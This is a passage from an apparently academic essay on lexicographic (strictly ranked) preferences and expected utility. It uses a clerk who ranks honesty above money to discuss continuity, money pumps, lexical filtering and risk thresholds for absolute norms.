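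The vertical line gives the first entry of her list, −f. Only lotteries with the same f are left unranked by −f, and they differ by an arrow along the line. We repeat the procedure for these arrows alone. The improvements among them all point upwards, so the second entry is g, and the whole list is (−f, g). Each round removes at least one dimension. Lotteries over n outcomes have n − 1 dimensions, so there can be at most n − 1 rounds.

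For a clerk with a steep weighting, the line has a slight tilt. If a false entry costs her 100,000, an arrow is an improvement whenever it raises

500 × g − 100,000 × f

She is indifferent to any move along the line, so the first round is enough. The more weight she gives to norms, the closer the line is to vertical.

If we ask only that a single expected utility never reverse the strict clerk's preferences, the vertical line in the picture is the only one that qualifies, so this utility would have to ignore money entirely. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes a similar result in a setting without lotteries, where only one function and its positive multiples are compatible with a strict ranking once we add a continuity requirement.

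### The missing price of a violation

In ordinary expected-utility theory, we can choose the zero and the unit of the scale freely, and everything else is fixed. A list leaves us more freedom. Blume and colleagues give the general rule, which for a pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) allows us to replace them with

u₁′ = a × u₁ + b

u₂′ = c × u₂ + d × u₁ + e

Here a and c must be positive, but b, d and e can be any numbers. The unfamiliar term, d × u₁, means that we can add any multiple of the higher entry to the lower one without changing any preferences.

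The next table adds a second form, which has a 1% risk and brings in 700, and shows the effect of changing only d.

| Option | d = 0 | d = 1,000,000 | d = −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sign for 700 at a 1% risk | (−0.01, 700) | (−0.01, −9,300) | (−0.01, 10,700) |
| Sign for 500 at a 1% risk | (−0.01, 500) | (−0.01, −9,500) | (−0.01, 10,500) |
| Falsify for 500 | (−1, 500) | (−1, −999,500) | (−1, 1,000,500) |

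The options stay in the same order in every column because we compare the second entries only when the first entries are equal, and then d × u₁ adds the same amount to both.

The clerk's preferences therefore don't determine what a false entry is worth in money. A false entry looks like a large loss when d is 1,000,000 and a large gain when d is −1,000,000, but both columns describe the same preferences. We could measure the price that a steeply weighted clerk puts on a false entry by finding the risk at which she is indifferent between signing for 500 and refusing. A risk of 0.5% would mean a price of about 100,000. The strict clerk is not indifferent at any risk, so we can't calculate a price from her choices.

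Other comparisons still have a definite meaning. Going from no risk of a false entry to a 2% risk lowers her first entry exactly twice as much as going to a 1% risk. When the risks are equal, we can measure how much she values 700 over 500 in the usual way, with lotteries over sums of money.

### How many entries an agent needs

A list with two entries covers many cases outside ethics. Blume and colleagues describe an investor who wants above all to avoid ruin. The first entry is 0 if she goes bankrupt and 1 if she doesn't, and the second is her wealth. She chooses the investment with the lowest chance of bankruptcy and considers expected wealth only when investments tie for the lowest chance. They add that a list can represent any preference defined by whether a constraint is met. The constraint could be a norm that the clerk either keeps or breaks.

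They also credit the economist John Chipman with using such lists to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose someone's first aim is to own a million, and a lottery ticket is her only way of getting it. She buys the ticket, however poor the odds, because it gives her some chance. Insuring her house doesn't change that chance, so she decides about insurance by an ordinary, cautious utility function.

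A third entry can break remaining ties. In an example adapted from *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000), the clerk ranks honesty first, expected money second, and low variance in money third. The third entry can be minus the square of the money, because when two lotteries have the same expected money, the one with the lower variance also has the lower expected square. We use the square instead of the variance because variance is not itself an average of utilities. A certain 500 scores (0, 500, −250,000), and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing scores (0, 500, −500,000), so she takes the certain 500.

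If there are infinitely many outcomes, a finite list may not be enough. For example, if an endless rule book ranks each rule strictly above all the later ones, the list needs an entry for every rule. Hausner's theorem covers such cases, but Nakamura notes that his method does not in general tell us how many entries there will be. A further theorem, in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017), shows that the levels can come in any order, including one where there is always another level between any two.

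Fishburn gave a more direct derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). He showed that the levels of the hierarchy come from sorting preference intervals, the gaps between a better option and a worse one, into classes. McCarthy and colleagues count one gap as infinitely larger than another if even the tiniest chance of closing the first is preferred to an almost certain chance of closing the second.

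For example, the clerk prefers getting nothing for certain to a lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of a false entry and an honest 500 otherwise, and she would still prefer it however much smaller the chance were. The gap between an honest entry and a false one is therefore infinitely larger than the gap between 500 and nothing. The gap between 700 and nothing is comparable with the gap between 500 and nothing, because she would prefer a chance of 500 to a sufficiently smaller chance of 700. Each class of comparable gaps gets one entry on the list.

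Fishburn added an axiom that limits the number of levels, to guarantee a finite list even when there are infinitely many outcomes. Nakamura objected that this axiom is not stated directly in terms of what the agent prefers, and proposed a replacement that is. The condition for a limit of two entries applies to any four options A, B, C and D in descending order of preference. If the gap from A to B is infinitely larger than the gap from B to C, then the gap from B to C must not be infinitely larger than the gap from C to D. A clerk who ranked honesty strictly above money, and money strictly above neat handwriting, would violate this condition and need a third entry. Nakamura proved that a longer chain of the same kind can limit the list to any chosen length.

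### One outcome worse than all the rest

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, looked for a simple condition that produces exactly two entries. They were thinking of AI safety, but the condition applies to any agent. Under their axiom, Safety First, one outcome is so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among the lotteries without it.

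Safety First only compares some risk with no risk, but together with independence it also determines how to compare two risks. Suppose option X has a 1% chance of the terrible outcome and option Y has a 3% chance. Both include a 1% chance of that outcome, so by independence we can remove this shared part and compare the rest. The rest of X is completely safe, while the rest of Y has a 2 in 99 chance of the terrible outcome. By Safety First, X is therefore better, however good Y's other outcomes may be.

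Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under the axiom, Hausner's three axioms and continuity among the safe lotteries, every safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the terrible outcome has the utility (−1, 0). The first entry of a lottery's utility is minus the chance of disaster. The second is the chance of safety multiplied by the average utility when the outcome is safe. For example, an option that is 80% safe, with an average utility of 10 when it is safe, scores (−0.2, 8). They also extend the result to sequences of decisions.

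The theorem suits death better than dishonesty. All outcomes as bad as the terrible one share the utility (−1, 0), and every other outcome must be better. If a false entry were the terrible outcome, two false entries could not be worse than one, and a false entry that brought in 500 would be no better than one that brought in nothing. Treating all terrible outcomes as equal is reasonable for a patient, who gains nothing from pain relief once she has died. But a clerk who has made one false entry may still want very much to avoid a second. We can represent her preferences by the pair (−n, m), where n is the number of false entries and m is the money. These preferences satisfy Hausner's axioms but violate Safety First.

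### Infinite prices and infinitesimal gains

We can also write the clerk's utility as a single number if we allow numbers that are infinitely large or infinitely small. An infinitesimal is a number ε that is greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that Debreu's strict ranking of pairs, which no real-valued function can represent, has the utility

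u(h, l) = h + ε × l

The lower value still counts, but no finite amount of it adds up to any ordinary difference in the higher one. A false entry that brings in 500 has a score of −1 + 500ε, which is below zero because 500ε is still infinitesimal.

A theorem of logic guarantees that such numbers make sense. If we can satisfy every finite selection from a set of requirements, some mathematical structure satisfies all of them together. Let the requirements be the ordinary truths of arithmetic, plus the statements that a number H is greater than 1, greater than 2, greater than 3, and so on. We can satisfy any finite selection of these by letting H be a large enough ordinary number. So there is a number system in which the usual rules of arithmetic hold and H is greater than every ordinary number. We can then let ε be 1/H.

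If we multiply the clerk's utility by H, we get H × h + l, which is the formula for a steep weighting with the infinite number H in place of W. H works where minus infinity failed because it obeys the rules of arithmetic. A 20% risk of losing H lowers expected utility by 0.2H, and a 1% risk lowers it by 0.01H. These amounts differ, so the three medicines come out in the right order.

The lower value has to remain finite, however. If someone offered the clerk 2H for a false entry, she would score −H + 2H = H and accept. Rizza's results on combining rankings exclude infinitely large values of the lower utility for this reason.

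Rizza also shows that any positive infinitesimal works: if ε represents the clerk's ranking of sure outcomes, so do 5ε and ε². So the infinite price H, like the number d, is not a fact about the clerk. We can infer from it that she ranks honesty strictly above money, but nothing more about how much she cares about honesty.

We can translate lists into such numbers more generally. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, work with numbers that are sums of powers of an infinitesimal, such as

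3 − 2ε + 5ε²

We compare two of these numbers at the lowest power of ε where their coefficients differ, and the number with the larger coefficient there is greater. This is the same as comparing lists of coefficients, such as (3, −2, 5), from the first entry down. Pedersen and Alexander prove that complete preferences over gambles have an expected utility in a number system of this kind if they are coherent, which means roughly that no combination of exchanges the agent is willing to make leaves her with a loss. The proof does not require continuity or an upper limit on the stakes.

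### Norms that cannot be compared

So far the clerk has been able to compare any two options. Suppose she now has two norms, one against false entries and one against revealing confidences. She ranks both strictly above money, but she cannot say which violation is worse, or that they are equally bad. Her preferences are then incomplete, and a single list cannot represent them, because for any two lists, either one ranks above the other or they are equal.

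We can represent her with two lists:

(honesty, confidentiality, money)

(confidentiality, honesty, money)

She considers one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on both lists. If one option involves a false entry and the other a breach of confidence, each does better on one list, so neither is at least as good as the other. Adding money to one of them, whether 500 or 500 million, doesn't change this. If two options protect confidences equally well and only one is honest, the honest one does better on both lists, and she prefers it whatever it costs. If two options are equal on both norms, she chooses the one with more money.

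McCarthy and colleagues prove that if an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy a strong form of independence, some family of lists of utilities represents them, although both the family and the lists may be infinite. This goes some way towards proving a claim by von Neumann and Morgenstern. They thought the completeness axiom "very dubious" and said that one could do without it by using lists of utilities, but they gave no details.

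### Is this still expected utility?

Expected utility cannot represent a strict ranking of risks if it has to be a single real number. But the formula for expected utility works just as well when utilities are lists, and continuity only ensures that each list has a single entry. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that independence is the essence of the theory. On that view, the clerk's strict ranking fully qualifies as an expected-utility ranking.

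Lists are easy to find if their entries don't have to be averages. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, proved that lists of real numbers, compared like words in a dictionary, can represent any ordering of any set of options, without any assumptions about lotteries. We can see why by asking of every option, in the same order, whether it is at least as good as A, at least as good as B, and so on through all the options, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The better of two options gets a 1 wherever the worse one does, and at least one more. So at the first question where their answers differ, the better option has the 1.

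Lists of this sort can represent even the preferences of someone who assigns minus infinity to a false entry. She is indifferent between a guaranteed false entry and a 1% chance of one, so we can give both the same list. But we cannot get her lists by averaging the utilities of the outcomes. The average for a 1% chance of a false entry and a 99% chance of an honest one would fall strictly between the utilities of the two entries, and much closer to that of the honest one.

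## Is it irrational to hold a strict ranking?

The strict clerk's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and violate only continuity. By Hausner's theorem, they can still be represented by expected utility if the utilities are lists of numbers. Whether violating continuity is irrational depends on why a rational person should obey the axioms. The usual reason is that people who break them can end up paying for something they already had.

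### Money pumps

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays much more. The dean can therefore move her from the full post to the assistant one, then to the associate one and back to the full one, charging $20 each time. This is the money pump philosophers use to defend transitivity.

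A money-pump argument is meant to show that an otherwise rational person who breaks a certain axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free. For the argument to work, she must know the whole scheme in advance, since anyone can lose money to a person who knows more.

The dean's scheme fails this test. If the academic looks ahead, she sees that she would pay to trade the associate post for the full professorship. Accepting the second trade would therefore bring her back to the full professorship with less money, so she stops after the first trade and keeps the assistant post. But the dean can change the order by first asking for $20 to let her keep the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for free, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post for free.

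She works backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post over the full one. Turning down the associate post would therefore leave her as an assistant professor. She prefers the associate post to that, so she would accept it. If she refuses to pay the dean, then, she ends up with the associate post. She prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20, so she pays, although she could have kept her job for free by turning down every offer.

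Breaking independence costs money in a similar way. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she holds the one-in-three chance in two stages: a draw she has a two-in-three chance of surviving, then a coin toss for the $3 million. An exploiter offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses and survives the draw, he will offer her a certain $1 million in place of the coin toss. She can foresee that she would accept, which would leave her now with only a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so she pays the fee.

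She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay the fee would leave her with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers the lottery she already holds, so she pays. Again, she could have kept what she had by refusing both offers.

Neither scheme works on the strict clerk. She accepts only trades that move her up a ranking with no cycles, so they cannot leave her with a worse version of what she started with. Her preferences also satisfy independence, which means she ranks two options the same way before a draw as after it, so she has no reason to pay for protection against her own later choices.

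We can extend this to any scheme with a finite number of offers and draws. The strict clerk can then face only finitely many lotteries, whether at the start or partway through, so a steeply weighted clerk who puts enough weight on avoiding a false entry ranks them all exactly as she does. The two therefore make the same choices, and anyone who could pump the strict clerk could also pump an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

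A clerk who assigned minus infinity to a false entry would be less safe. Once a form carried any risk of a false entry, she would be indifferent between keeping her department's 500 and giving it away, so she would have no reason to refuse a demand for it. Gustafsson also argues that incomplete preferences expose an agent to a money pump, which is a problem for the clerk who cannot rank honesty against confidentiality.

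### Paying to remove a tiny risk

Gustafsson wants to defend all four axioms, but for continuity he finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". In the clerk's case, suppose a form has a one-in-a-billion chance of putting a false entry on the record, and someone offers to remove the risk for 100. The strict clerk pays, and she would still pay 100 if the chance were one in a trillion. In that case, she would almost certainly be where she would have been anyway, but with 100 less. A steeply weighted clerk who priced a false entry at 100,000 would pay at most 0.0001 to remove the one-in-a-billion risk.

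The seller can make the risk as small as he likes without lowering his fee. Gustafsson proposes that a rational agent would not pay a fixed amount for something she would almost certainly have had for free by walking away. He admits that this principle may be less plausible than the ordinary one, which forbids only losses that are certain. The difference matters because the clerk's money does buy what she wants most.

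People can also violate continuity by ranking a good outcome above everything else. Someone who ranks immortality this way would pay a fixed sum for any chance of it, however small. This case mirrors the clerk's, and Gustafsson makes the same argument against it. It may be more dangerous in practice, since a swindler only has to persuade her that his pill has some chance of working.

One could reply that a fixed fee is worth paying if a false entry is infinitely worse than losing money. Gustafsson answers that the agent would then pay any finite sum for the smallest improvement in her chances, which he finds fanatical. But he concedes in a note that infinite differences in preference might justify such behaviour. His argument is therefore compelling only for agents who have no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference. The clerk's strict ranking is such a difference, so the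 argument cannot refute it without a separate reason to think that infinite differences are always irrational.

The remaining objection is to what she values. She would spend her department's entire budget to reduce the chance of one false entry from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. Most people would find that absurd because they think honest records are not worth that much, but she isn't contradicting herself or defeating her own aims. Their objection is a good reason for an employer to prefer a clerk with a steep weighting, but it depends on a judgment about the value of honesty that doesn't follow from any axiom.

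### From small losses to large ones

Someone who rejects continuity for catastrophes will probably accept it for everyday stakes. Most of us will risk a small loss for a chance of a small gain, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, call "continuity for easy cases". Larry Temkin had argued in 2001 that people who accept continuity in easy cases must also accept it in hard ones, where a chance of a small improvement has to compensate for a risk of a huge loss. He assumed that their ranking is transitive and that they can substitute equally good things for one another. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a flaw in his argument but showed that a better proof is possible. They thought it was harder to say what we should conclude from that proof.

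A simple example shows roughly why small steps lead to a large one. A series of outcomes starts with a small gain at the top, followed by the present situation and then a hundred small losses that end in a catastrophe. Suppose that every outcome between the top and the bottom is exactly as good as a 50-50 chance of the outcome just above it or the one just below. Given independence, all the steps are then the same size. The catastrophe is a hundred steps below the present and the gain is one step above it, so the present is as good as a lottery with a 1 in 101 chance of the catastrophe and the small gain otherwise. Uneven steps would change the probability, but it would still be greater than zero.

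To avoid this result, someone with a strict ranking has to say that at least one step in the series is not small. At that step, no odds of a gain can compensate for the loss. This is hard to believe of pain, because if we go from a mild headache to agony by slight increases, no single increase looks large enough to rule out compensation.

A norm can supply the missing step. If the clerk records a payment of 1,000 as 1,001, the figure has barely changed, but she has gone from keeping her norm to breaking it. She still has to decide what counts as breaking it. Rounding 1,000.40 down to 1,000 is normal bookkeeping, rounding 1,400 down to 1,000 is not, and many cases fall in between. But offices do draw such lines, for example by telling clerks to round to the nearest pound, and she can reasonably care which side she is on.

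### Lower values that never matter

Continuity can also seem too demanding. Someone might value her chance of immortality above everything else and also prefer green socks to red ones. Continuity would require her either to give up some tiny chance of immortality for the green socks or to admit that she doesn't really prefer them. It is hard to see why reason should require this, since she can sensibly say that she likes green socks better and would choose them whenever the choice didn't affect her chance of immortality.

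However, she may never get to use this preference, because two ways of buying socks are unlikely to leave her with exactly the same chance of living forever. If the chances differ by one part in a trillion trillion, she must choose by that difference and ignore the colour. If she can't see a difference, she still has a reason to keep looking for one, since even a slightly better chance is worth more to her than any number of socks.

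The colour would affect her choice only in unusual situations. For example, if two online auctions close in a few seconds and she has to bid on one without time to find out which is better for her chance of immortality, she can bid on the green pair. Otherwise, she might as well forget about colour, because even thinking about it takes time and effort that she could use to live longer. Although her ranking has two levels, she would behave almost exactly like someone who cared only about immortality.

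Rawls thought that a strict order works only if its earlier principles have a limited application and set definite requirements that people can fulfil. Otherwise, he warned, the later principles "will never come into play". He thought the principle of utility would fail this test, because a society that had to produce the greatest possible satisfaction before considering anything else would never get to the later principles. He supposed that a society can satisfy the principle of equal liberty, so that principle can come first.

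Rawls accepted this restriction to reduce our reliance on intuition. He thought that if two people weigh equality against total welfare differently and neither can give reasonable grounds for the weights, they have no rational way to continue the argument. People who use a strict order don't have to balance its principles. This is an advantage over a steep weighting, since the clerk who gives a false entry a weight of 100,000 may find it hard to explain why the weight isn't 90,000. Rawls admitted, though, that a strict order seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment".

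The clerk's norm passes his test when she knows what her actions will lead to. She can't do better than making no false entries, and on most days she can meet that standard in hundreds of ways. These all tie, so she can choose among them by cost, speed or kindness to the claimants. She would be much worse off with a slightly different top value, such as making the records as accurate as possible, because she could always check one more figure, and doing so would always take priority over money.

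This advantage depends on certainty. If every entry might be mistaken, and the chance of a mistake differs slightly between methods, then she can always improve on "no false entries" too.

### Ignoring small differences

The natural solution is to ignore small differences in the higher value. Let each option again be a pair (h, l), and suppose the clerk treats two options as tied on h if their h values differ by no more than 1. She then compares tied options by l.

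| Comparison | Difference in h | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) or (2, 0) | 1 | the lower value | (1, 5) |
| (0, 10) or (1, 5) | 1 | the lower value | (0, 10) |
| (2, 0) or (0, 10) | 2 | the higher value | (2, 0) |

She prefers (1, 5) to (2, 0), (0, 10) to (1, 5), and (2, 0) to (0, 10), which is a cycle. If she starts with (2, 0), an exploiter can offer her (1, 5), then (0, 10), and then (2, −0.1). She accepts each trade and ends up with 0.1 units less of the lower value than she started with. The strict ranking was immune to money pumps, but ignoring tiny differences in the higher value has made her vulnerable to one.

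The psychologist Amos Tversky discussed rules of this kind, called lexicographic semiorders, in 1969. The academic in the dean's office follows one. She puts salary first, but she ignores a difference of $500 and chooses by prestige instead, while a difference of $1,000 is large enough to count.

Sometimes we ignore small differences because we can't perceive them. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, he chooses the one with less sugar for his health. So he prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he has a sweet tooth, so he prefers three lumps to one.

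The cycles arise because closeness is not transitive. For example, 0 is close to 1 and 1 is close to 2, but 0 is not close to 2. We can remove the cycles by sorting the higher-ranked value into fixed grades. If 0 and 1 count as low and 2 as high, the order from best to worst is (2, 0), (0, 10), (1, 5), and nobody can exploit the clerk with a money pump.

The drawback is that the grades need edges. With an edge at 2, scores of 0 and 1.9 count as equal, but 1.9 and 2 fall into different grades, and no amount of the lower-ranked value can make up for the gap of 0.1. The choice of edges can also decide the result. If 0 is low and both 1 and 2 are high, (1, 5) ranks above (2, 0) instead of below it. For most values, such edges are arbitrary. A norm has its own edge, between keeping it and breaking it, which is another reason strict rankings suit norms better than quantities such as welfare or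 length of life.

### Lexical filtering

An agent may also be unable to tell which option is better on the higher value. Kuutti Lappalainen proposed a method for such cases, called lexical filtering, in an essay published on 17 August 2026. The essay was written for *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an event on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism. The event dealt with the worry that people who want to do the most good overall may have no idea which of their options does so.

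Lappalainen's agent has imprecise probabilities. She keeps a set of estimates of how likely things are, all of which seem reasonable, instead of a single estimate. One option is better than another on a given value only if it does at least as well on every estimate and better on at least one. When the estimates disagree, she moves down to the next value.

This means that the lower values decide the choice much more often. With a single estimate, a difference of one in a trillion in the higher value is enough to decide, but several estimates may often disagree about which option is better, and the choice then depends on the lower value. Someone who cares above all about total welfare, but often can't tell which act would increase it, could use honesty or kindness to choose. Lappalainen thinks she would have no good reason to ignore those values, since following them wouldn't contradict her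 highest value when it doesn't favor either act.

But the method can produce cycles too. We can restate Lappalainen's example with three plans for reorganising the clerk's files. The table gives two estimates of how many false entries each plan would prevent, and how much money it would save, in thousands. A negative estimate means the plan would cause false entries.

| Plan | Prevented, by one estimate | Prevented, by the other estimate | Money saved |
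|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two estimates differ on whether A or B is better for honesty, so the clerk decides by money and prefers A. They also differ on B and C, so she again decides by money and prefers B. But C is better for honesty than A on both estimates, so she prefers C to A whatever it costs. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

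An exploiter can even increase the number of false entries by moving her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. Suppose each swap adds 0.5 false entries on average. This is too little to change any of her three preferences, so she accepts every swap. She ends up back at plan A with an average of 1.5 more false entries, although she ranks honesty strictly first.

The cycle has the same cause as before. She can't distinguish A from B on honesty, or B from C, but she can distinguish A from C. If indistinguishability were transitive, the plans would fall into grades of honesty and the cycle would disappear.

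Her choice also depends on which plans are available. If she has all three, C eliminates A because it is better for honesty, and B then beats C on money, so she chooses B. If someone withdraws C, she chooses A instead. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, showed that this is a general risk when people use a secondary criterion because their primary one doesn't determine the best option. He suggested formal conditions that a secondary criterion should meet. Lappalainen is less worried, because C affected the choice by giving her a reason to eliminate A. This is a fair answer when all three plans are available together, but it doesn't stop the exploiter, who offers them two at a time.

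Lappalainen, crediting a point by Anthony DiGiovanni, describes another odd result, in which the clerk pays to avoid learning something. Suppose that, by both estimates, plan X prevents an average of four more false entries than plan Y, while Y saves slightly more money. The clerk prefers X. She could first find out whether an old register is genuine, which has a 50% chance by both estimates. By one estimate, X prevents 10 more false entries than Y if the register is genuine and 2 fewer if it is forged. By the other, these figures are reversed.

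She can see in advance that, whatever she finds out about the register, the estimates will then conflict about which plan is better for honesty, and she will choose Y to save money. As she sees it now, switching to Y would add four false entries on average, so she would accept almost that many to avoid examining the register. People normally think that free information can't make a rational person's decisions worse.

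Lappalainen's remedy for the pump is to compare whole plans of action rather than one swap at a time. Making all three swaps leads to plan A with 1.5 extra false entries by both estimates, while refusing them all leads to plan A without the extra entries. Refusing is better for honesty, so money doesn't affect the choice. A similar comparison rules out paying to ignore the register, because she can plan to examine it and still choose X.

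To carry out such a plan, the clerk must sometimes pass up an option that is better at that moment by the lower value, because she has already ruled out its outcome by the higher value. Lappalainen accepts that this takes a weak form of resoluteness, the willingness to stick to a plan that one would otherwise abandon. Gustafsson rejects resoluteness as a way out of money pumps. He argues that if a person has already lost the chance to keep something for free, the loss is a sunk cost, and merely having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it. Lappalainen can reply that the clerk follows the plan because she still ranks honesty first. But at the later choice her estimates disagree about honesty, so it is unclear which option honesty gives her a reason to choose.

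The remedy also requires her to foresee the exploiter's scheme, and Lappalainen grants that people with limited time and imagination may not. A clerk with a single estimate and an ordinary strict ranking doesn't need this foresight, because her preferences contain no cycle that someone could exploit.

The clerk could instead keep her several estimates but consider money only when two plans tie exactly on honesty by every estimate. When the estimates disagreed, she could choose either plan. Her preferences would then contain no cycle, although she could still happen to switch among the three plans in a circle. But money would almost never help her choose, and she would have no guidance in the cases that lexical filtering was meant to settle.

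## What does a top-ranked norm demand when breaking it is only a risk?

The clerk still has to decide whether to sign the form she has no time to read. Signing it brings in 500 and carries a 1% chance of a false entry. Her norm forbids falsifying a record but doesn't cover taking a risk of falsifying one. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, and Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argue that she cannot fill this gap satisfactorily. The Smith cited here is Michael Smith, not Martin Smith, who wrote *How to Model Lexical Priority*.

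The clerk needs an answer that depends on her evidence, so it doesn't help to tell her that signing is wrong if the form is in fact inaccurate. Huemer imagines that Chris leaves his office one night to use the restroom, unaware that a hungry bear is roaming the hallway. In one sense Chris has a reason to stay in his office, but he can't act on it because he doesn't know about the bear.

### Any risk, only certainty, or a threshold

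The strictest answer is that the clerk may not sign if there is any chance of a false entry. This forbids far more than signing unread forms. She could misread a figure even when she copies it with great care, so she could never make an entry. Huemer gives the example of someone who must never break a promise. Whatever this person does, there is a tiny chance that they once promised not to do it and have forgotten, so if any chance counts, everything they could do is wrong. A clerk who compares options first by their risk of a false entry fares a little better, because she can still pick the one with the smallest risk, but money and her other values will hardly ever affect her choice.

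At the other extreme, the norm could apply only when she is certain that an act would break it. She may then sign a form that is 99% likely to be false, if it brings in enough money. Since people are almost never certain, the norm would almost never apply, and ranking it first would have little point.

The remaining answer is to set a threshold of risk. Above it, the norm forbids the act whatever the benefits, and below it the clerk may weigh the benefits. Courts seem to work this way. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, yet no court can be certain of anyone's guilt. A judge who shares her view might convict only when guilt is at least 99% likely. But if she convicts a thousand people who are each exactly 99% likely to be guilty, she should expect about ten of them to be innocent. Each conviction meets her threshold, but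 she knows that the series as a whole will punish innocent people.

### Two skiers

Smith and Jackson made this problem precise with a case in which a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill several people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Suppose that killing him is absolutely wrong if he is endangering them by accident, but permissible if he is doing it on purpose. Suppose also that the threshold is 0.95, so one may shoot if he is at least 95% likely to be doing it on purpose.

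Now suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different group. Each is 96% likely to be guilty, and whether one is guilty has no bearing on the other. The threshold permits shooting the first skier, and it permits shooting the second. But the probability that both are guilty is

0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216

This is below 0.95. If we treat shooting both as one act, it has almost an 8% chance of killing someone innocent, so the threshold forbids it, even though it permits each shooting considered on its own.

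When two acts are permissible separately but not together, the explanation is often unproblematic. In one of Huemer's examples, a bomb technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but if she cuts both, it explodes. She may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone. The skiers are different, because shooting one has no effect on what shooting the other would achieve. Huemer therefore holds that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. He calls this principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

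Any theory that ranks the four combinations (shooting neither skier, only the first, only the second, or both) and permits the best satisfies this principle. If shooting the first skier is right whatever happens to the second, then shooting only the first is at least as good as shooting neither. If shooting the second is right whatever happens to the first, then shooting both is at least as good as shooting only the first. By transitivity, shooting both is at least as good as shooting neither, and the same steps show that it is at least as good as shooting only one. Shooting both is therefore among the best options, so the theory permits it. Theories of this kind include a finite weighting, which permits small risks automatically and which Huemer recommends, and a strict ranking of risks, under which one should shoot neither skier. The threshold violates the principle because its verdicts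 don't come from any such ranking.

If the top-ranked value is something to pursue, a threshold can also make two acts right together when each would be wrong alone. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor who agrees has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to keep working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Either gift alone would be a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But with both gifts, the chance that at least one artist produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so she should make both.

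Huemer notes that many absolutists would allow shooting even an innocent skier who threatens other people's lives. He prefers the example of the courts, because few people dispute that punishing the innocent is wrong.

### Limits on series of acts, and limits for each person

One could accept that the two shootings are not independent and apply the threshold to everything a person does. A person who has shot the first skier has then used up most of her permitted risk, so she may not shoot the second. Huemer argues that this rule, though it sounds reasonable for two acts, would be disastrous for courts. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and judges convict only if the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. After about a thousand convictions at that level, the chance that at least one innocent person has been punished passes 5%,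 and the courts would have to close.

It is also unclear whose acts should count. If every jury's convictions count, each new jury needs stronger evidence than the last. If only a juror's own convictions count, a first-time juror could convict someone with a 5% chance of being innocent, while a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance might need the chance to be no more than 1%. Two members of the same jury would then need different amounts of evidence to convict the same defendant.

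Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defended thresholds in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), a reply to the skier case. They argued that people who believe in absolute constraints are usually individualists, who think of duties as owed to particular people and do not add different people's complaints into one larger complaint. On this view, one may shoot each skier only if the evidence of his own guilt is strong enough to justify it. The skiers have no further claim as a pair, so if the evidence against each is strong enough, one may shoot both.

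Huemer examines a precise version of this idea, a rule that forbids any act that gives some particular person more than a certain chance of having her rights violated and judges all other acts by weighing their consequences. Courts could then stay open, since each innocent defendant faces only a small risk. He tests the rule, with the limit set at 10%, on a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end the war, each of which would save many more people than it killed.

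| Tactic | Innocent people at risk | Highest risk to any one of them | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 1 | 10.1% | forbidden |
| Bomb a building whose occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 500 | 10% | may be justified |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities to destroy | 10 million | 10% | may be justified |

The third tactic is certain to kill a million innocent people, yet the rule ranks it above a 10.1% chance of killing one. A defender could add that nobody may do what she knows will violate someone's rights, even if she can't tell whose. That would rule out destroying a city, but also running a court system, which the rule was meant to allow. The objection shows that the highest risk to any one person cannot be the only thing that matters, though individualists may still be right about the skiers.

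The rule would also give the clerk little help. Her norm protects the accuracy of the public record, so she may not owe each entry to any particular person.

### What she intends and what she does

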